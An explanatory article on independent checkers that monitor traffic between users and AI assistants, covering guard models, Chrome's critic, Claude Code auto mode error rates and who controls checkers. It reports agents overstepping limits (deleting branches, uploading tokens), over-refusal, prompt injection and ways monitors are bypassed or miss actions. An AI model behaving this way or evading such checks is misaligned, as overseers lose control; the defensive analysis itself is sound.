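# Independent checkers between users and AI assistants

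## What an independent checker is

An independent checker is a separate model, classifier or agent that reads what passes between a user and an AI assistant and can block it, change it or warn about it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper that presents one, describes such checkers as a common safety layer for deployed language models. "Independent" can refer to who runs the checker, which model it was built from, what it reads or who pays for it, and a product can be independent in any one of these ways but not the others.

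### One exchange, step by step

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant how to buy a tiger in America. The software around the assistant sends this message to the checker, along with an instruction to assess the user's side of the conversation, a format for the answer, and a policy. The policy is a numbered list of forbidden categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning, with plain-language notes on what each does and doesn't cover. The checker returns one word, "safe", and the message goes on to the assistant.

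The assistant tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. Before the user sees this reply, the software sends the checker the conversation again with the reply included, since an innocent question can still get a harmful answer. The policy is the same, but the instruction now tells the checker to assess the assistant's side. The checker returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code for criminal planning. Inan and colleagues treat checking the user's messages and checking the assistant's replies as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them.

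The surrounding software applies a rule to the checker's verdict to decide what the user receives. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the simplest rule. Let x be the user's message, y the assistant's reply, and s the verdict, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The user receives y with probability p(s = 1 | x, y) and a fixed refusal with probability p(s = 0 | x, y). Under this rule, the user with the tiger question reads a short apology and never learns about the zoo. The check requires a second full pass through a language model for every reply.

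Other rules are less strict. A company that uses Cloudflare's *Guardrails*, a hosted checking service, can have flagged messages logged for later review instead of blocked. Anthropic attaches checkers to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and when one flags something, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. These checkers also read files, search results and stored memory, so content the user didn't type can trigger a block.

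### Wrong verdicts and the threshold

A checker can flag an acceptable message, which is a false positive, or pass a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the checker flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it passes. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because harmful messages are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a checker has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the harmful messages but also flags 999 acceptable ones. Although both rates seem low, more than nine in ten of its flags are mistaken.

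A checker usually bases its verdict on a score. Llama Guard's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. The checker flags any item that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more acceptable ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) pictures all requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with the checker's boundary somewhere along it. Anthropic deliberately put the boundary well inside the benign stretch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls the probably harmless requests that the checker blocks a "safety margin". At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not a false positive rate, because it includes both correct and mistaken flags and is a share of sessions, not of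 acceptable requests.

Moving a checker's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other, and Anthropic attempted this in August 2026 by rewriting the rules behind its biology checker and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. It also says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for this. Such a figure is needed to judge the change, because a checker that simply flagged less would also produce fewer switches.

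### The parties

Most arrangements involve four parties. The user talks to the assistant or has it act on their behalf. The developer trains the assistant's model, and the deployer offers the assistant to users. The operator runs the checker and can change its rules or switch it off.

One organisation may hold several of these roles or share a role with another. If a bank gives its customers an assistant built on an OpenAI model and routes the traffic through Cloudflare, the customers are the users, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. Cloudflare and the bank share the operator's role, because Cloudflare runs the checker while the bank chooses which categories to watch and whether to log or block a hit. On Anthropic's own apps, Anthropic is developer, deployer and operator. It openly used this position in June 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products. Fable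 5 had the full set of checkers, while Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, had some of them lifted.

Vendors use other labels. For example, a company that builds a product on a model and sets the checker's policy is a "deployer" here but a "developer" in OpenAI's documents.

### Three families of design

Hosted third-party classifiers are the oldest family of independent checkers, and they were first used on human conversation. Google's Perspective API, dating from 2017, let publishers and online platforms submit a reader's comment and get back scores for toxicity, insult, threat and similar qualities. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. OpenAI and Microsoft offered comparable services. Customers of these services don't have to run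 a model themselves, but they can't control whether the service continues. Perspective API, for example, will stop after December 31, 2026, and Google offers no direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

Inan and colleagues listed four limits of these tools when used with chat assistants: they did not distinguish the user's message from the assistant's, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and their models were small. The researchers developed Llama Guard to address these limits. Meta released it in December 2023, and it became the first widely used guard model for chat. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify messages against a written policy. Llama Guard's policy is part of its input, so an operator can change the rules by editing text. Meta also published the model's weights, so anyone can run it.

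In the early results, much of the gap between checkers depended on whose policy had supplied the labels. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on a measure that summarises performance across all thresholds (1 is perfect), against 0.764 for OpenAI's service and 0.728 for Perspective. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, at 0.856 to 0.847. The researchers then raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872 by adding a few worked examples to its prompt.

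User-side agents, the newest family, take instructions from the user and report to the user. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a "warden" that reads a conversation for signs of manipulation. After each turn, it either sends the user a private note or stays silent; it cannot block anything. *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026) describes an agent that holds an outgoing request, applies the user's own restrictions, and can replace private details before releasing it.

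The families overlap. A guard model can run on a vendor's server, and the warden was an off-the-shelf language model with a suitable prompt. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats buying a service and running a model locally as two ways to get the same second model.

### Why a separate checker at all

Assistants already learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, so developers need a reason to add a second system. They usually cite defence in depth, the idea that no single safeguard is perfect, but an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the next. Anthropic makes this argument for Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes it for OpenAI's models. The argument holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail on different requests, because a second safeguard adds little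 if it misses the same attacks as the first.

A checker is also easier to change than an assistant. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same, but within three weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. A separate checker is even more useful to a company that deploys a rented model, since it generally cannot retrain that model. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting adolescents who use chatbots, points out that external checkers work with any model.

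Refusal training does not address failures in which the user has asked for nothing wrong. An assistant that browses the web may read a page with planted instructions and act on them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls Google's browsing model inherently vulnerable to this and describes a separate model that vets each proposed action. An assistant may also be pursuing a hidden goal against the user's interests. The warden exists to catch this case, because nobody can rely on such an assistant to report itself.

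Independent checkers also have drawbacks. In some of its launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing power on its internal policy-checking model. Stricter moderation can make an assistant refuse harmless requests. Attackers can also target the checker itself, and Inan and colleagues warn that a crafted message may alter or bypass Llama Guard's verdict. A checker can judge only what passes through the point where it is placed, a limit that Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) stress in *guardscope* for assistants that act through several channels at once.

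### Four senses of independence

In a 1993 report on Space Shuttle software, the US National Academies called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of outside checking and divided it into three dimensions, which NASA still uses. Under NASA's *SWE-141*, technical independence means the reviewers took no part in developing the software. Managerial independence means they answer to a separate chain of command and choose their own scope and methods. Financial independence means the developing organisation does not control their budget.

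For AI checkers, these correspond fairly well to lineage, control and interest. Information must be added as a fourth, because a checker and an assistant that read the same deceptive text may both be misled by it. Each kind of independence must also be judged relative to a particular party, since the deployer may fully control a checker that the developer cannot influence.

**Control** concerns who can change the checker or switch it off. Suppose a company runs its assistant on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and checks it with gpt-oss-safeguard on its own servers. The company writes the policy, and OpenAI cannot alter or disable the checker. But the checker is less independent in other ways, because it is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, it reads the same conversation as the assistant, and the company that profits from the assistant pays for it. A deployer that controls the checker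 can also skip it while claiming to run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program ran, to expose this.

**Lineage** concerns whose model and training data the checker comes from. A deployer that puts Llama Guard in front of an OpenAI-based assistant gets a checker with a different lineage, because Meta built Llama Guard on Llama 2. The deployer still runs and pays for both systems, and both read the same messages. Training data can make the lineages less separate. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's training prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published, so its lineage would be less separate from a Claude assistant's, even though different companies built them. Dividing a checker into several roles does not give it several lineages. In *GuardianAgentFlow*, one component rewrites a request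 and another checks the rewrite, but both can run on the same model weights.

**Information** concerns what each system has access to. Chrome's vetting model receives only a summary of the action that the assistant proposes, and none of the web content that might have corrupted the assistant. Google built the vetting model with Gemini, the same model it checks, and also operates and funds it. Its independence therefore comes entirely from receiving less information, and Parker accepts that this leaves less context for the decision. A checker can also gain independence by having access to more information than the assistant. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which the assistant cannot detect from within one conversation.

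**Interest** concerns who pays for the checker, and so whom its operator has reason to please. A user might subscribe to a warden from a small firm that rents the underlying model from the developer of the assistant being checked. The user's money gives the firm a reason to serve the user. But the warden and the assistant still share a lineage, the warden reads nothing that the assistant does not, and the developer could change or withdraw the warden's model. The shared lineage is realistic, since Wachowiak and colleagues used Google's Gemini models for both the warden and the assistant in their study with human participants. A subscription also doesn't guarantee that the firm will put the user's interests first. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that whoever supplies a user's agent inherits the platforms' incentive to profit from attention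 and purchases, unless users can inspect and override the agent's preferences and move to another provider without losing their data.

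## Deciding where the checker sits and what it may do

A checker can judge only what passes through it, so an operator has to choose where in the exchange it reads and how much. The operator also has to decide what the checker may do about a bad item and what happens when it gives no answer.

### Input, output, stream or action

Checking the user's message saves the most work, because it can stop a request before the assistant starts on it. It can also keep private details from reaching the company that hosts the model. Grafana's *Set up guards*, the manual for a hosted checking service, describes how the deployer's software sends each request to the service before calling the model and by default waits up to five seconds for an answer. But a check on the user's message misses harmful replies to innocent questions. An assistant that works with files and web pages also needs a check on the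 text it reads from them, which may be far more than it gets from the user.

Checking the finished reply lets the checker examine the words that would do the harm, but the user sees nothing until the assistant has written the whole reply and the checker has read it.

A streaming checker reads the reply while the assistant is still writing and cuts it off if it finds a problem. The user sees text without delay, but may have read the worst of it before the checker steps in, and the checker has to judge unfinished text. The surrounding software also needs a rule for handling a reply that has been cut off. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs behind an output filter that can stop a reply partway. According to Anthropic's error reference, if the filter fires before any text or tool call has begun, the program resends the request once and shows an error if the filter fires again.

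Assistants that run commands, fill in forms or send messages need a check on each action before it runs, because flagging the final report does not restore a deleted database. One task may contain hundreds of actions, so the delays add up. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on vetting programming assistants' commands, measured a median of 3.2 seconds per approval. At that speed, checking 200 commands adds almost eleven minutes. An operator can save time by exempting kinds of action that seem harmless, but any harmful actions of those kinds then go unchecked.

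A checker can also miss actions because of where it sits. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an assistant's decision can take effect and worked out which of them a checker covers from each of several positions. A gateway between the assistant and its tools reads the full content of requests, but only those that pass through it. Monitoring in the operating system records nearly every action, but it leaves out the content and includes the activity of unrelated programs. An operator who needs both full content and broad coverage has to combine positions or close the routes that the checker does not cover.

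Connecting a checker also involves deciding whether the program may retry a request the checker has denied. Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can attach their own policy check to Claude Code. Earlier versions could re-send a request that this check had denied, sometimes to a different model, before showing the user the denial. Anthropic has since changed this, reasoning that such a denial concerns the request's content, not the model.

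### How much the checker reads

Showing the checker everything the assistant reads helps it tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one, but anything in its input can also mislead it. Instructions planted in a web page reach every model that reads the page, and an assistant's explanation of why its action is safe may convince the checker as well as the assistant. Long inputs also cost more to process. Withholding text reduces all of these problems but risks leaving out a fact the checker needs to reach the right verdict.

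The operator can also give the checker facts that the assistant never had. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that runs each command in an isolated sandbox and gives the checker a short report of what the command changed. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of a run. Approval took no longer with the report than without it, the sandbox added about half a second per allowed command, and the cost rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. In two tasks described in the paper, Claude Code's own checker, which had no such report, allowed a command that did exactly what the user had asked for but also had a destructive side effect. One command overwrote source code, and the other dropped three database tables. The reports gave the paper's checker enough evidence to block both.

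### Blocking, rewriting, warning or referring

Blocking gives the strongest protection but does the most damage when the checker is wrong. Some designs reduce that damage by telling the assistant why it was blocked and letting it look for another way to finish the task.

Rewriting removes the offending part and lets the exchange continue. Grafana's service can replace text that matches a pattern, such as a social security number, with a fixed marker. Rewriting suits content that software can find mechanically and that the assistant does not need. But some programming assistants cannot replace a prompt before the model reads it, so for those the service can clean only the stored copy.

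The effect of a warning depends on who receives it. A warning written to a log doesn't stop anything, but it lets an operator see how often the checker is wrong before turning on blocking. A warning to the user relies on the user's attention. The checker can also warn the assistant. When a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions, Claude Code attaches a note telling the assistant to distrust the content and return to the user's request. An assistant already following the planted instructions may disregard the note, so this method works better alongside other defenses than alone.

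A human who is asked to decide can bring knowledge that no checker has, provided they are still paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most individual commands are harmless. Still, the contrast suggests referring only a few large decisions to humans.

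A checker can also refer a doubtful case to a second, slower checker. *Parallax* (2026) tested this with 50 legitimate actions from ordinary software development. When a classifier judged every type of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50. When a language model reviewed the types that the classifier tended to flag wrongly, the system blocked none. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with wrongly blocking up to about 6% of legitimate actions. A second check can also release harmful actions that the first had caught, and the measurements of Claude Code below quantify that loss.

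### When the checker gives no answer

Checkers sometimes time out, lose their connection or return verdicts the surrounding software cannot read. A system "fails open" if the exchange then continues unchecked, and "fails closed" if it stops.

Grafana's service fails open by default, so requests still go to the model when the service is unreachable, though the deployer can change this setting. For stored conversations, the same product fails closed. If it cannot load the redaction rules and has no earlier copy of them, it refuses to store anything. The two defaults reflect different risks. A customer notices a missing reply at once, but unredacted personal data can sit in a database for years. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the checker, and without an alarm, operators can mistake a week-long outage of the checker for a week without incidents.

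Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it denies an action if the action needs a verdict and none arrives, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. If Anthropic's servers do not offer the check for a session, the program sends its own requests to a classifier. If automatic checking is unavailable when a session starts, the user gets approval prompts instead. Failing closed is the better default for an assistant that can delete files, because refusing an action causes a delay, while a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

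### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's browsing assistant in Chrome uses a checker that reads very little. A planning model reads the user's request and the current web page, then proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of that action and decides whether it serves the user's stated goal. The browser carries out the action if the critic approves it; otherwise the critic vetoes it and returns feedback, and the planner tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

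Hiding web content from the critic protects against pages that try to hijack the assistant. Suppose a shop's page contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the user's address to another site. The planner reads the text and may obey it, but the critic sees only a proposal to send an address somewhere during a search for T-shirts, which it can reject. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". The planner has read the page, so the page may still influence the critic through the proposal.

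Under this design, the critic cannot tell whether the page supports the action. If the user asked for the cheapest T-shirt, the critic can confirm that a T-shirt is going into the cart, but not whether the page listed a cheaper one. It therefore cannot distinguish a good action from one that fits the goal but rests on a false premise.

Google covers part of this with other checks. While the planner is working, a classifier reads each page for planted instructions and can stop actions based on a page that it flags. Separate gating functions, also shielded from web content, limit the assistant to sites that are relevant to the task. The first release left out a planned distinction between sites that the assistant may only read and sites on which it may also act. The user has to confirm before the assistant opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and the assistant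 is meant to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so text on a page cannot influence it. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so outsiders can assess its design but not how often it is right.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and some switched the prompts off altogether. Anthropic was also keeping a log of cases in which the assistant had gone further than anyone wanted. The assistant had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a production database. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a classifier that replaces the prompts and approves or blocks actions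 in the user's place. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though it also blocks dangerous actions that have other causes.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the assistant read and search files freely, and allows most edits inside the project folder because the user can review and undo those with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users can set their own rules for particular commands, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the assistant run arbitrary code.

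The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict; otherwise the action runs. Only a small share of actions need this slower reasoning. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first one's processing.

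Both stages read the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the assistant writes about its actions, so that the assistant cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they can include files and web pages with planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results and attaches the warnings described earlier.

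Anthropic tested other selections of text. Adding the assistant's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses but made it block actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the selection it chose. If the assistant cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name found through a search from one the assistant made up.

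Anthropic has since restored some context. By September 2026 the classifier also read the project's standing instructions. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks for such work first and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. Checks like these give the classifier more facts without adding the assistant's account of them.

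The fixed part of the policy explains how to interpret actions and consent. Each organisation can edit the other part, which lists trusted systems, forbidden categories and exceptions. Anything the assistant chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them. But it finds those limits by rereading the transcript, so it can lose one when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

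After the checker blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit, but by September it refused the action and let the assistant continue.

### Error rates of the two stages

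Before August, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: actions from its employees' ordinary work, real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
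| 1,000 artificial data leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reads only what the first has flagged, so it can withdraw flags but never add any. It withdrew about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct flags on overreaching actions and about 4% of those on data leaks. This may be worthwhile for a long unattended task, since the first stage's 8.5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the work constantly. An operator guarding a production database might prefer to keep the first stage's verdicts.

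The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that went unnoticed. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage, which tends to make the result look better than it is. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission for more than the user meant. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

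### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview on one subscription plan and advised people to use it in isolated environments. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. By November auto mode was the standard starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra processing in August, but only announced a plan to do the same for business and cloud accounts. Every check still adds a round trip to a server.

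Anthropic justified the August change chiefly by comparing auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

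Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester for every command would have lowered the miss rate only slightly, from 11% with auto mode alone to 10.4%.

The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a classifier to catch. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the study, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI assistants, accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is better, but points to the 11% that it lets through.

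Evidence from real sessions is weaker but shows the same pattern. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing.

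Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen. On a set it had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

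Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Little can be learned about the checker from this test, because with all safeguards off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. The effect of a checker is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival programming assistant, where attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Willison would like more independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions.

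### An outside stress test

The least favourable figures come from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling stale jobs or deleting old files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much was at stake. The items the user had authorised sat beside similar ones the assistant was supposed to leave alone.

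The assistant attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a false negative rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%. The share of tasks the assistant completed safely rose only from 29.7% without the checker to 32.8% with it.

Part of the gap from Anthropic's 17% false negative rate comes from actions that the classifier never judged. Auto mode allows 93 of the 253 actions without checking them, and 51 of those were unsafe. Excluding all 93 lowers the false negative rate to 70.3%, so the exemption explains less than half of the gap. It also raises the false positive rate to 31.9%, because the safe actions among the 93 had all counted as correctly allowed.

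The larger part of the difference between the two rates comes from the cases themselves. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed theirs close to the line between permitted and forbidden. Telling which side of that line an action falls on often requires knowing the state of the system, such as who owns a job, and that information tends to appear in the tool results that auto mode withholds from the classifier. They stress that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. A false negative rate describes a checker on a particular workload, so an operator whose users make vague requests about shared systems should expect a rate above 17%.

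The stress test has limits. It used one assistant model in simulated environments and ran each request once. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and a human who relabelled 50 of them agreed on 44. The test also predates the changes Anthropic made over the summer, and nobody has published a repeat of the test on the current version. Raising the stakes made the classifier stricter. Between low-risk and high-risk settings, the false negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

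An operator who repeats such a test should count every action that changes something, including those the checker is set to skip, because the user bears the consequences either way. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though it has made auto mode the default.

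## Deciding who controls the checker

Whoever controls a checker decides which mistakes it makes and who finds out about them. That party can loosen a rule, raise the threshold or switch the checker off, and the people who rely on it may never notice. The controller could be the developer, the deployer, the user, an outside company, or a public body such as a regulator or government department.

### Five possible operators

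The table gives the usual answers to five questions about each operator. Contracts can change any of these answers, and many arrangements combine two rows. For example, a bank may pick the categories while Cloudflare runs the classifier.

| Operator | Who writes the policy? | Who can switch the checker off? | Who reads the logs? | Who hears an appeal? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
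| Developer | The developer, for all its customers | The developer | The developer, which may share some with the deployer | The developer's staff | The developer, within its terms of service |
| Deployer | The deployer, often from a vendor's template | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer's complaints staff | The deployer, to its own customers |
| User | The user, or whoever wrote the default settings | The user | The user, and the supplier if the checker runs on its servers | Nobody; the user overrides the verdict | Mostly the user, who bears the loss |
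| Outside company | The company, within options its customer selects | The company or its customer | Both | The company, then its customer | Whoever the contract names |
| Public body | A legislature or agency | The agency, or a court | Agency staff, and sometimes auditors | The agency, then a court | The state, where the law allows claims against it |

A developer knows how it trained the model, sees attacks on all its customers at once and can retrain a classifier within weeks. But it is also judging its own product, and it tends to write one set of rules for very different customers. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling discussed below, Anthropic worked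 promptly with the government and other companies to fix this. The agency still had to wait for its supplier to fix the problem.

Deployers know their customers and the laws they must follow as businesses. A bank can set its checker to look for unlicensed investment advice, which a developer serving everyone has little reason to forbid. But a deployer loses business whenever the checker blocks a paying customer, and because the deployer holds the logs, it can relax the rules without anyone outside finding out.

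Giving the user control puts the decision with the person whose money, privacy or judgement is at risk. It does nothing against a user who means harm, because that person will switch the checker off. User control therefore works much better against harms to the user, such as manipulation or a leaked address, than against harms to other people. It also depends on the default settings, since many users will never write their own policy.

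An outside company that sells a checker has no assistant of its own to defend, and it can compare attacks on several developers' models. But it depends on its customer for money and access to traffic, which limits how freely it can find fault. It can also stop offering the service, as Google is doing with Perspective API.

If a public body controls the checker, voters and courts can hold it to account, and it can demand records that a company would refuse to show a customer. But it can also do more damage with the checker than a company can, because it can prosecute people for what the checker finds. An agency that reads everyone's flagged conversations is running a surveillance system, whatever its policy says it checks for. Public control also loses much of its value when the state uses the assistant, because the state is then checking itself. In 2026 this problem led to an open conflict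 between the US military and Anthropic, while OpenAI reached an agreement with the military.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On February 27 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work on those terms. OpenAI says it kept control of the checkers.

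OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI deploys the models only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates. It promises to run and update its own classifiers, which it says let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

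OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than the company's three limits. It forbids the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". If the Department decided that some weapon no longer needed human control, this clause alone would not forbid the use. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken it. The published clauses give a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but none states this rule for laws and policies in general.

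OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement does not allow. The argument is a good one when the weapon has to work without a connection. But a weapon with a reliable link could in principle query a model in a data centre, and the classifiers would then have to catch that use.

On March 2 the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The addition also covers personal data bought from commercial sources. The Department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" makes the rule hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to match names across two databases may look the same whether the analyst is tracking Americans on purpose or has included them by accident. The classifier also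 cannot see what the analyst does with the answer.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, and its "full discretion" over the safeguards appears in its own description, not in the quoted clauses. It has not published the classifiers' policy or error rates, and it does not say whether they block a request or only record it. It also does not name anyone outside the two parties who can read the logs. OpenAI's verification is independent of the Department, but OpenAI is also the Department's supplier and could lose the contract if it objects too often. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI, and the Pentagon had just cut it off. Amodei also offered no evidence that outsiders could test.

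OpenAI also does not explain what happens when a classifier blocks a request that an officer considers lawful and urgent. Somebody has to decide such cases, and the Department had just accused Anthropic of wanting to decide them itself.

### The case against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department had its own version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

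Anthropic had much less technical control than OpenAI says it has. Claude Gov included a checker that gave each prompt a risk score, but the checker could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. According to the Northern District of California, the two prohibitions were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department used the model. OpenAI makes a similar point when it criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies.

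Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He signed the formal decision on March 3.

The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

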